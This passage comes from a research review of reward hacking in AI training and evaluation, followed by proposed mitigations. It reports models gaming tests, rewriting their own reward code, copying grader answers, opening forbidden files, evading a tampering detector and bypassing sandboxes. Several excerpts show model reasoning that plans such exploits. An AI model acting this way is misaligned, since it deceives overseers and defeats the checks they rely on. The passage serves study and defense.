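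High exposure at the start also doesn't determine which exploit the model ends up with. In some runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first. The model still produced the second pattern occasionally, so the two could be compared during training. In another run, the model had stopped producing the pattern that the judge accepted more often, and the first one remained.

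### Estimating exploits too rare to see

If a model's starting habits matter this much, developers would like to measure them before hacking becomes visible. EleutherAI tried starting a model's answers with reasoning from a copy trained on exploits. This is a form of importance sampling, a statistical technique that samples a rare event from a process in which it is common, then corrects for the difference.

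The copy, called the donor, was a GPT-OSS-20B model that the group trained on exploitative solutions without any reasoning. When the donor then solved the same problems with reasoning, it still produced exploits in about a third of cases. From answers that began with the opening words of that reasoning, EleutherAI calculated

estimated exploit rate = (1/m) × Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Here m is the number of answers and yᵢ is the opening of answer i. Eᵢ is 1 if the finished answer contains an exploit and 0 otherwise. The opening has probability p under the studied model and q under the donor, and the fraction corrects for the difference.

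The studied model was itself learning to exploit checkers, so EleutherAI could compare the estimates with rates from ordinary sampling at several points in the model's training.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 3,400 |
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 15 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 220 |
| 25 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 90 |
| 44 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 15 |

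At the first checkpoint, the estimated exploit rate was about 100,000 times too low. The formula would give the right answer with unlimited samples, provided the donor could write every opening that the studied model might. In practice, a few likely openings can account for most of a model's exploits, and the donor may never produce them. The early estimates were based on one to ten successful exploits. By checkpoint 76 the estimate was too high, at 1.4, which is impossible for a probability.

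The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Using only the first few checkpoints, the trend correctly separated the six kinds of exploit that later became common from ten cases in which exploits stayed uncommon. But this was an easy test, because eight of those ten cases came from models that had not trained on exploits.

### Accidental first, deliberate later

The estimates failed partly because the donor's openings led the model to think about exploits from the beginning, and most early exploits did not start that way. EleutherAI searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in 62.5 percent of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, compared with 16.7 percent of the 192 exploits at checkpoint 44. When the words did appear, they typically came 74 percent of the way through the reasoning at checkpoint 15 and 41 percent of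 the way through at checkpoint 44.

If these samples are typical, exploits that looked accidental became about four times as common between the two checkpoints, while those that looked deliberate became more than 30 times as common. Most of the total increase came from exploits the model had reasoned about.

These figures come from supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. EleutherAI trained the model to imitate examples of other exploits, so the model did not discover hacking through its own search for reward. The group chose fine-tuning because it was more predictable and allowed more experiments.

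The model that Beigi and colleagues trained went through a similar change in actual reinforcement learning. It first treated its hacks as correct and later recognized them as wrong. At step 140, for example, it acknowledged that its exploit did not solve the problem but submitted it because it would pass the tests. However, a search for suspicious words can miss some deliberate hacks. When Beigi and colleagues questioned the model directly, about a third of the exploit knowledge it revealed had not appeared in its written reasoning.

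### From one loophole to the next

A model that has learned one loophole may need less exploration to find another. In an early demonstration, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained language models on a curriculum of increasingly serious ways to game a task, starting with flattery of the user's political views. In a small share of rollouts, models that had completed the curriculum rewrote the code that computed their own reward, although no earlier stage had trained them to do so. Learning the easier loopholes led the models to one they would rarely have reached directly.

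Beigi and colleagues took a model that already hacked and closed two of its three loopholes. Within 60 steps, 49 to 61 percent of rollouts used whichever loophole remained. The model got better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more, which suggests that its understanding guided the change.

Models can also make such discoveries during use, without training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) let models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with access to files, one of which contained the hidden answer. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they found and opened that file. Once a model had opened it, it almost always did so again in later games.

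Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never opened the file in this test. In a different test by Roth and colleagues, where the loophole was a bug in the game's code, the two models exploited it in 50 and 40 percent of trials, respectively. Their failure to use one loophole was therefore a poor predictor of whether they would exploit another.

### What prior knowledge adds to search

In these experiments, whether a language model started hacking often depended on what it already knew. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed honest through more than 100,000 attempts during reinforcement learning. When it was first shown roughly 190 examples of cheating, the same algorithm, loophole and number of attempts led it to cheat almost always. Most of the increase came during reinforcement learning, since the examples alone had barely changed how often the model cheated.

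Knowing about a hack isn't always enough for a model to learn to exploit it, as with Llama-3.1-8B and the GPT-OSS models trained on documents. The model must also use the hack often enough to collect rewards, and gain more from it than from honest work. But models don't always need outside help. Two of the eight models discovered the Countdown-Code cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and o4-mini had used it without any examples from the researchers.

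Search could also matter more if developers make language models explore more widely. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) trains one copy of a model to look for unfamiliar solutions and another to learn from what the first one finds. This improved math accuracy. The same method could plausibly find more unusual exploits too, although the reported gains concern math and not hacking.

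A training run without hacking is thus weak evidence that the environment is safe for other models. A developer could reuse the same problems and faulty test with a model fine-tuned on another model's answers, and cheating in about one in 80 of those answers might be enough to make the fine-tuned model hack.

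## What developers and evaluators report

Most of the experiments so far used small models and loopholes that researchers left open on purpose. Companies that train the largest models also run into unplanned loopholes, and some have described what happened. Other evidence comes from evaluators, who give finished models new tasks and count how often the models take an illegitimate shortcut. A capable model can find a shortcut on its first attempt at a task, without trial and error, so a high hacking rate in an evaluation doesn't show that the model found its shortcuts by exploring during training.

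### Hacks that spread during coding training

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early account of hacks that arose and spread while models trained on coding tasks. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces some of the reasoning these models wrote during training. One model wrote that it could make a verification function always return true, and another that it could read a variable inside the test. A third, whose program kept running out of time, wrote that the tests only called the main function and checked what it returned. Its reasoning ended with a plan to have the program report success immediately when the input was empty, without doing the real work.

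This is evidence about exploration during training, since a hack that passed the tests in one of these attempts would have earned reward. The models searched by reasoning about how the tests worked and what they would accept, whereas Go-Explore used bursts of random moves. Chance still affected whether a given rollout began to reason this way, and once the hack had earned reward, training could make such reasoning more common.

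Rogero also cites the Qwen team, which tracked a coding model's benchmark score during training with and without a blocker for hacks. Rogero takes the comparison as some evidence that training reinforces successful cheating. When the team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

Unintentionally rewarded behavior can also spread without any cheating. In April 2026, OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT had kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. It had trained a model with a reward meant to produce a "Nerdy" personality, and that reward happened to score answers higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures. The model learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used its outputs to fine-tune new models, which picked up the habit. This was an accidental version of Prime Intellect's secret-word experiment. The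 model did not need to explore far to find the reward, because ordinary sampling can produce an occasional mention of a goblin.

### Training a model that already knows the hacks

Anthropic's November 2025 study, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, examined what else changes in a model that learns to hack. The researchers gave a pretrained model knowledge of possible hacks, through artificial documents or hints in the prompt, and then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's real training runs. According to Rogero, deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research all increased drastically. How the model came to know the hacks mattered little for the study's question, and supplying the knowledge presumably ensured that training would have hacks to reinforce. Golechha and colleagues later adapted the study's method.

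An independent replication suggests that the supplied knowledge can matter a lot. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so an honest solution would generally fail. As in the original study, the prompt hinted at the available hacks, which here were ending the program before the tests ran and writing the expected outputs into the code. Even with these hints, some runs never learned to hack.

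Jose and Stastny then trained the model beforehand on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. After that, the model was hacking in nearly every run within 10 to 15 steps. The documents both described the hacks and approved of them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the descriptions or the approval made the difference.

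Both studies examine training, but mainly what happens once a model knows about a hack. They show that a model can learn to use hacks it has heard of, and what else it may learn in the process. They are weak evidence that exploration alone would have found the same hacks.

### Loopholes that outpaced repairs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes unplanned hacking in the company's own training runs. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits and changed the training environments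 so that it would not learn them again.

This case bears directly on training, because the behaviour was absent from the earlier copy of the model and appeared during the run. Anthropic believes the habit of writing the notes spread from environments that mentioned a reviewer to those that didn't. If so, the model did not have to discover the notes separately on each task. Hacks spread between problems in a similar way in Deng and colleagues' runs.

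By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them, and hacks and misconfigured tasks were "outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and reviewed them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

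The share of environments that a model could have exploited is unknown. It may be lower than the flagged share, because many flagged tasks may have been merely broken, or higher, because some flawed environments escaped detection and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings. Even if only 2 percent were hackable, a training step that drew on 100 environments would include two hackable ones on average. At that rate, a model would need little exploration to encounter a loophole, and whether it exploited one would depend more on what it already tended to try.

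### A deliberately trained reward seeker

Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to see what a model would become without such checks, so they took one from the company's large Opus class and trained it on 80 real environments with known flaws. Monitoring had caught a model hacking in some of these environments during a real training run, and reviewers had found that hacking was possible in others.

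The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In tests where another language model simulated every tool, the trained model was willing to tamper with its own reward function and attack simulated outside systems to succeed at a task. The same model before this training misbehaved less in Anthropic's cybersecurity simulations.

That before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence than the other reports that training caused the behaviour. But it cannot show how readily a model finds loopholes, because Anthropic chose the environments for their known loopholes. The experiment also used a higher concentration of flawed tasks than ordinary training, which would mix them with many sound ones.

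The blog Astral Codex Ten adds that the model behaved no worse than a regular Opus model on tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It misbehaved on those tests only when the prompt said its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The training therefore seems to have taught the model something about graded tasks in general, not just particular exploits. Such a model could deliberately search new tasks for loopholes. It is also closer to the reward-pursuing agent that Turner did not expect standard training to produce, although Anthropic had picked the environments for their flaws.

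OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Rogero describes a related experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 on assumptions about what users, developers and the grader each wanted, then tested what it did when a person's instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. The experiment measured what the model had come to pursue, not how it discovered a particular hack.

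### Shortcuts on first contact

When evaluators test a finished model, its parameters stay fixed and no reward changes its behaviour. It can still explore in the everyday sense by looking through files or trying commands, and it sometimes finds an exploit on its first attempt.

Rogero recounts Anthropic's March 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking a benchmark called BrowseComp, then used its internet access to look for the answers and decode them. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones, all in independent runs. Random actions would almost never produce this sequence of steps. The model could plan it because it understood how benchmarks work.

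Some shortcuts need little planning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task that requires the model to extract certain record numbers from a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 used two calls to list the contents of the task folder, find a file that the grader used and copy the precomputed answers from it.

A model may also improvise a shortcut after honest work fails. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to design a protein, supposedly so that a manager could assess its abilities. After the environment had rejected seven of its designs, the model found a colleague's submission. It wrote that it shouldn't look at the file, then opened it with its next command. In the best-known case of this kind, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests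 they had been given.

None of these cases shows a model learning by exploration, but training may have contributed to them. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, according to Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, models often learn reward hacking in training. A model that has earned reward for fooling many different checkers may try to fool a new one immediately. To an evaluator, this looks the same as a shortcut the model invented on the spot.

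Improvised shortcuts can also enter the training of other models, as o4-mini's did in the Countdown-Code experiments of Khalifa and colleagues.

### The same base model, trained two ways

The benchmark evidence most relevant to reinforcement learning is Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two models share an architecture and pretraining data, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Thaman gave both the same office-style technical tasks, such as cleaning data, analysing logs, speeding up code and reconstructing lost records. V3 used an exploit in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, with a similar gap in all four kinds of task.

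R1-Zero's higher rate is what one would expect if reinforcement learning had rewarded shortcuts. But Thaman measured only the finished models, and calls the comparison observational because all their training after pretraining differed. The benchmark also lacks a result for their shared base model, so reinforcement learning may have raised R1-Zero's rate, fine-tuning may have lowered V3's, or both. The two models completed similar shares of the tasks, 77.8 percent for V3 and 81.2 percent for R1-Zero, so a large difference in capability is not an obvious explanation.

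A finished model's hacking rate matters for further training because it becomes the new base rate. Suppose a developer trained both models on these same tasks using GRPO, with 16 rollouts per group, and the exploits passed the checker. About 91 percent of R1-Zero's groups would contain at least one hack from the first step, compared with about 9 percent of V3's.

Making the honest work harder also increases the rate of hacking. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but left the available exploits unchanged. All 13 models in the benchmark hacked more often on the harder versions. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent and o3's from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not used any exploits on the standard tasks, used them in 1.8 percent of cases on the harder ones. Thaman cautions that the smallest increases are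 not individually significant. Harder problems also led to more hacking in Wong and colleagues' training runs, where the model learned from its successful hacks, but the increases in Thaman's benchmark occurred without any learning.

### Why the benchmark rates differ so much

Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hacking rate, 0.8 percent. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were at the high end, with 50.9 percent and 62.8 percent, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

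These rates describe finished models only. A low rate could mean that a developer left fewer loopholes in its training environments, penalized the hacks it detected, or trained the model against hacking in some other way. It could also mean that the model seldom noticed the loopholes in these 25 scenarios.

In CheatBench, published three months earlier, Phan and colleagues tested nine AI agents on ten kinds of task, including mathematical research, writing and board games. For most kinds of task, they planted a clue that led to a reference answer or other forbidden help. Three models appear in both sets of results.

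| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the three in both, but the rates differ and the other two models rank in the opposite order. Even within CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62 percent of the mathematical research tasks but in none of the writing tasks.

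Single examples are even weaker evidence of how common hacking is. Rogero reproduces a 2025 result from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which a model hacked in 80 percent of attempts. Asking for a solution that used only methods the task's designer likely intended raised the figure to 95 percent, and asking the model not to reward hack lowered it to 70 percent. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, point out that METR's cases come from particular tasks and testing set-ups and are not an estimate of how often the most advanced models hack in general.

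### Exploration, knowledge, capability and opportunity

A finished model's hacking rate depends on what share of tasks contain a loophole, how often the model finds it, and how often the model then exploits it. If every task has one loophole, a model that finds 20 percent of them and exploits half of those has a hacking rate of 10 percent. A model that finds half and exploits 20 percent of those has the same rate, even though it is better at finding loopholes and less likely to exploit the ones it finds.

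Phan and colleagues measured how often models found planted clues and, separately, how often they acted on the ones they found. On a matched set of tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did both less often than three newer models. Newer models may therefore be both better at finding loopholes and more inclined to use them. However, the results varied widely between tasks. GPT-5 cheated more often than the newer GPT-6 Astra on writing tasks (95 percent versus 35 percent) but less often on protein-design tasks (5 percent versus 70 percent).

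How often a model cheats also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and passes its commands to the computer. When Phan and colleagues moved the model Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's harness to a general-purpose one, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6 to 96.6 percent, though its training had not changed. For GPT-6 Astra, the same kind of switch lowered the rate slightly, from 51.7 to 49.2 percent.

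The number of available loopholes also has a large effect on how often models hack. When Thaman restricted access to files and tightened the checks, the average hacking rate across the same models fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. Two models with the same tendency to hack could therefore get very different scores on two benchmarks. A training run with many faulty environments could also produce more hacking than a run with few, even if the model explored the same way in both.

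Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Capability may be necessary for an intricate exploit, but it doesn't determine whether a model will use one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks, with no clear trend as capability rose. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet, while Claude models bypassed their sandbox's restrictions. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5 and 87.9 percent, but Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, while o3 used them in 11.8 percent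 of cases.

Prior knowledge is the hardest of these factors to measure from outside, because evaluators rarely know which texts, examples and training environments a model has seen. Even a developer with full access may be unable to trace a behaviour to its source. In September 2026, Anthropic investigated why, during a security test, Claude Mythos 5 had disregarded evidence that it was acting on real systems. The company examined training data and production models going back to the Claude 4 series. It found examples of this biased reasoning in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more frequent during training, and the company could not identify a single cause.

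To isolate the effect of exploration, a developer would need a comparison like Deng and colleagues', which varied the number of rollouts per problem. None of the developers' reports described here includes such a comparison, and none gives the rate at which a model used a particular hack before reinforcement learning began.

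## Changing what the agent is rewarded for or may explore

Repairing loopholes one at a time, as Anthropic did in April 2026, or penalizing a known exploit, such as Metoyer's reset button, deals only with flaws that someone has noticed. Other researchers have tried to change the agent's objective or its search so that it would avoid even loopholes its designers had never thought of. Some of these proposals keep the agent from reaching an unintended reward channel, and others remove what it would gain there. Quantilization limits how often the agent ends up in such a channel, without preventing it entirely.

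### Leaving exploration to a mentor

The most cautious proposal leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter describe an ideal agent that weighs many hypotheses about how its environment works. At each step it takes the most probable hypotheses until they cover a fixed share β of its belief, say 95 percent. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those hypotheses. Such an agent rarely tries anything new, because a new action would usually go badly under at least one plausible hypothesis. The agent hands control to the mentor when it suspects that the mentor could earn much more than its own cautious plan would.

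This protects against events that nobody has described to the agent. Let E be something that has never happened, such as the agent seizing the keyboard that sets its reward. Take the true description of the environment and alter it so that reward drops to zero forever once E occurs. The agent's experience cannot count against the altered version, because the two versions agree until E happens. If β is high enough, the altered version stays among the hypotheses the agent considers, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or calls the mentor. The probability that it is ever the first to cause E is at most

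(1 − β) / w

where w is the weight the agent initially gives the altered version. If w is one in a million, keeping this probability below 1 percent requires a β of 99.999999 percent. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while first would help, since wrong hypotheses lose weight and w rises.

The designers don't need to recognize E, but they must trust the mentor not to cause it, because the guarantee no longer holds once E has happened. The true environment must also be among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and calls on the mentor less and less often, but they cannot say how long this takes. The agent can be computed only in very simple settings, so they offer it as something to approximate. They cite an experiment by Gaskett in which an extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

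### Penalties for straying from a known policy

A milder approach lets the agent explore but subtracts a penalty from its reward when it strays from a base policy that already behaves acceptably. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan) compares two ways of measuring how far it has strayed. A penalty based on actions compares what the agent and the base policy would do in the same situation, while a penalty based on states compares how often they end up in each situation.

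The difference matters in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the base policy's. But the shortfalls add up and typically push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, which a limit on states penalizes directly.

Limiting states also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Then

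true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Here D is the chi-squared divergence. Calculating it means dividing how often the new policy visits each state and action by how often the base policy does, averaging this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtracting 1. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and D = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If D is 4 instead, the bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward might have dropped.

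Designers more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose the new policy spends 10 percent of its time in a state that the base policy visits 0.1 percent of the time, and the two otherwise behave alike. D is then about 9.8 and the KL divergence about 0.37. If the base policy visits the state only 0.001 percent of the time, D rises to about 1,000, but the KL divergence rises only to 0.83. A KL penalty therefore does little to deter a policy from visiting a very unfamiliar state for a very large reward.

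*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL penalties fail when the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. One experiment added a random error to the true value of each of up to 65,536 options and picked the option with the highest total. Searching through more options kept improving the true value of the choice when the errors followed a normal distribution, but the true value never rose significantly above zero when extreme errors were common enough.

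Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalties in four environments where actions have lasting consequences. The table gives true rewards, which are in thousands for traffic and glucose. Both penalties are based on the chi-squared divergence, and the limit on states also covers the actions taken there.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Limit on actions | Limit on states | Trained on true reward |
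|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The limit on actions prevented the collapse in true reward, but it did not beat the base policy in the pandemic or glucose simulations. The limit on states beat the base policy in every environment. For glucose, it achieved about 86 percent of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, but for the pandemic it achieved only about 11 percent, perhaps because good pandemic policies look very different from the base policy.

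These scores use the best penalty strength found for each method, which a designer who cannot measure true reward would have to guess. The formula can be used to choose a strength, but it depends on r, which is also unknown. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework. Neither kind of limit does much about an exploit that the base policy already uses fairly often, because using it more would barely make the agent differ from that policy.

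### Removing the gain from tampering

An agent that gets the chance to tamper with its reward won't do so if tampering doesn't improve its score. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about what its designers value. This alone doesn't prevent tampering, because the agent could tamper with the evidence. Suppose a chess program thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 to its designers and a one-third chance that it is worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. Its best plan would be to lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at +1. The program would take that reading as proof that losing is good, so the plan has an expected value of 1.

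Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent predicts each action's reward in two ways, from its model of what the sensor will show and from its beliefs about what the designers value. It may take the action only if the two predictions agree. With the rigged sensor, a loss gives a reading of +1 with certainty, but the agent's beliefs about its designers give that reading only a one-third chance, so the restriction forbids this rigging. Losing with an unrigged sensor has an expected value of −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this restriction, the agent's objective does not depend on the sensor reading. In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with a rigged sensor. The restricted agent usually had only states with unrigged sensors to choose from.

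The proof covers an agent that takes a single action, and it requires the designers to supply initial beliefs that match the agent's predictions whenever the sensor is accurate. It also assumes that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it, which isn't true of the house robot that accidentally short-circuits its sensor in the shower.

Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, analyse a simpler rule that goes back to Schmidhuber. The agent judges every imagined future by its current reward function, even if that function would have changed by then. In the grid with one diamond and three rocks, if the agent could rewrite its reward function to count rocks as +1, pushing everything into the goal area would earn 4 points per step. Under the current function, which counts each rock as −1, the same future is worth 1 − 3 = −2 per step, so the agent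 gains nothing by planning the rewrite.

If the current function is wrong, an agent may avoid having it corrected. In one version of the grid, the function initially rewards rocks instead of the intended diamonds, and passing a person's square corrects it. An agent that anticipates how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the person and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always keep its current goal has no reason to avoid the correction, so it ends up collecting diamonds. But that agent won't protect its reward function from accidental changes either.

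The rule requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. It does not stop the agent from feeding false information to an intact reward function. To prevent that, Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world, which works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. They had not yet turned these principles into practical learning algorithms.

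### Feedback about an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built and tested an algorithm designed to remove the agent's incentive to tamper with its feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to evaluate the other, and is trained only on that evaluation.

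Suppose the agent works half the time and tampers with its feedback half the time. The supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. If the feedback were about the action taken, tampering would earn 10 and working 1. With decoupling, tampering inflates half of the feedback about each action, so working averages 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering averages 0 + 5 = 5. Training therefore favours working by 1, the same margin as in the supervisor's original scores. The agent still tries tampering, but this raises the average for both actions equally.

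Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game about collecting apples, where the distance between two movable blocks stored the feedback. The first row of the table shows an ideal case in which the agent could not tamper with its feedback.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
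| Ordinary reward plus a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which the agent maximizes one step at a time. Without a reason to plan ahead, it tampered only when it came across the blocks while collecting apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to avoid setting it off by moving each block a little at a time.

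The approval scores came from a network trained on the true reward, so the test assumed a very well-informed supervisor. A human supervisor would have to judge actions without seeing their consequences, over something like 100 million steps. The proof also requires tampering to inflate all answers equally, so it fails if an action can inflate only the answers to questions about itself.

The corrupted-reward model gives a more general reason to let an agent receive feedback about one state while it is in another. Everitt and colleagues show that if at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn a state's true reward from any one state known to be safe, or by majority vote among reports from more than 2q states. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough. The house robot, for example, could ask someone in the kitchen about the shower. With feedback like this, thorough exploration makes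 the agent safer because each new state it visits gives it another report to compare.

### One step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the step-by-step idea to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits it only with

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

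where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. An early step that sets up a later hack earns nothing from the hack's success, unless the overseer also thinks the step is a good idea.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass. With MONA, it earned less proxy reward but did better on a hidden set of proper tests. The models tried the hack under both methods, so MONA worked by not reinforcing the hack's first step rather than by preventing attempts.

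In another test, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide on the loan. Nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

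MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hints returned because they improved those decisions. MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing the expected answers directly into the code. Farquhar and colleagues say such hacks are often easier to detect, and they advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

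### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor's quantilization keeps the reward unchanged but makes the agent maximize it less aggressively. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at or above a threshold, and stays there.

Suppose one of 100 states is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A reward maximizer may settle in that state and earn no true reward. Everitt and colleagues' analysis of the quantilizer assumes that good states are common, so that at least 10 states have a reward of 0.9 or more, at least 20 have 0.8 or more, and so on. With a threshold of 0.9, the quantilizer avoids the corrupt state at least 9 times in 10, and earns at least 0.9 when it does. Its average reward is therefore at least 0.81, and its regret is at most 0.19.

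| Threshold | States guaranteed to qualify | Chance of avoiding the corrupt one | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 95% | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 80% | 0.76 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 50% | 0.49 |

A low threshold lets in too many mediocre states, and a high one leaves too few good states to make drawing a corrupt one unlikely. The best threshold is 1 − √(q/n) for q corrupt states out of n. With ten corrupt states out of 100, the guarantee drops to about 0.47. These guarantees are averages over the random choice of state, and an agent that draws a corrupt state stays in it.

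Everitt and colleagues tested a quantilizer on a 25-square grid with one corrupt square and up to four good squares worth 0.9 each. With four good squares and the recommended threshold of 0.8, the quantilizer averaged a true reward of 0.77, while a Q-learning agent that acted randomly 10 percent of the time averaged 0.01. With only one good square, the quantilizer's average fell to 0.05 at the same threshold because good squares were no longer common.

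Ordinary exploration noise does not protect an agent the way a quantilizer does. If most actions lead to the corrupt state, random actions usually lead there too, whereas a quantilizer chooses among states rather than actions. For realistic tasks, it would have to choose among policies that get their reward from different states, and Everitt and colleagues call their version of this unsuitable for practical use.

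*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. Everitt and colleagues expect the method to suit CoastRunners, where giving up about 20 percent of the score would mean the options included many ways of winning the race. It would suit Montezuma's Revenge much less well, because a random pick from Go-Explore's best routes would use the treasure room bug 89 percent of the time. The quantilizer also visits every state before it chooses, so it doesn't prevent harm when a single visit does lasting damage.

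### What a tight limit can exclude

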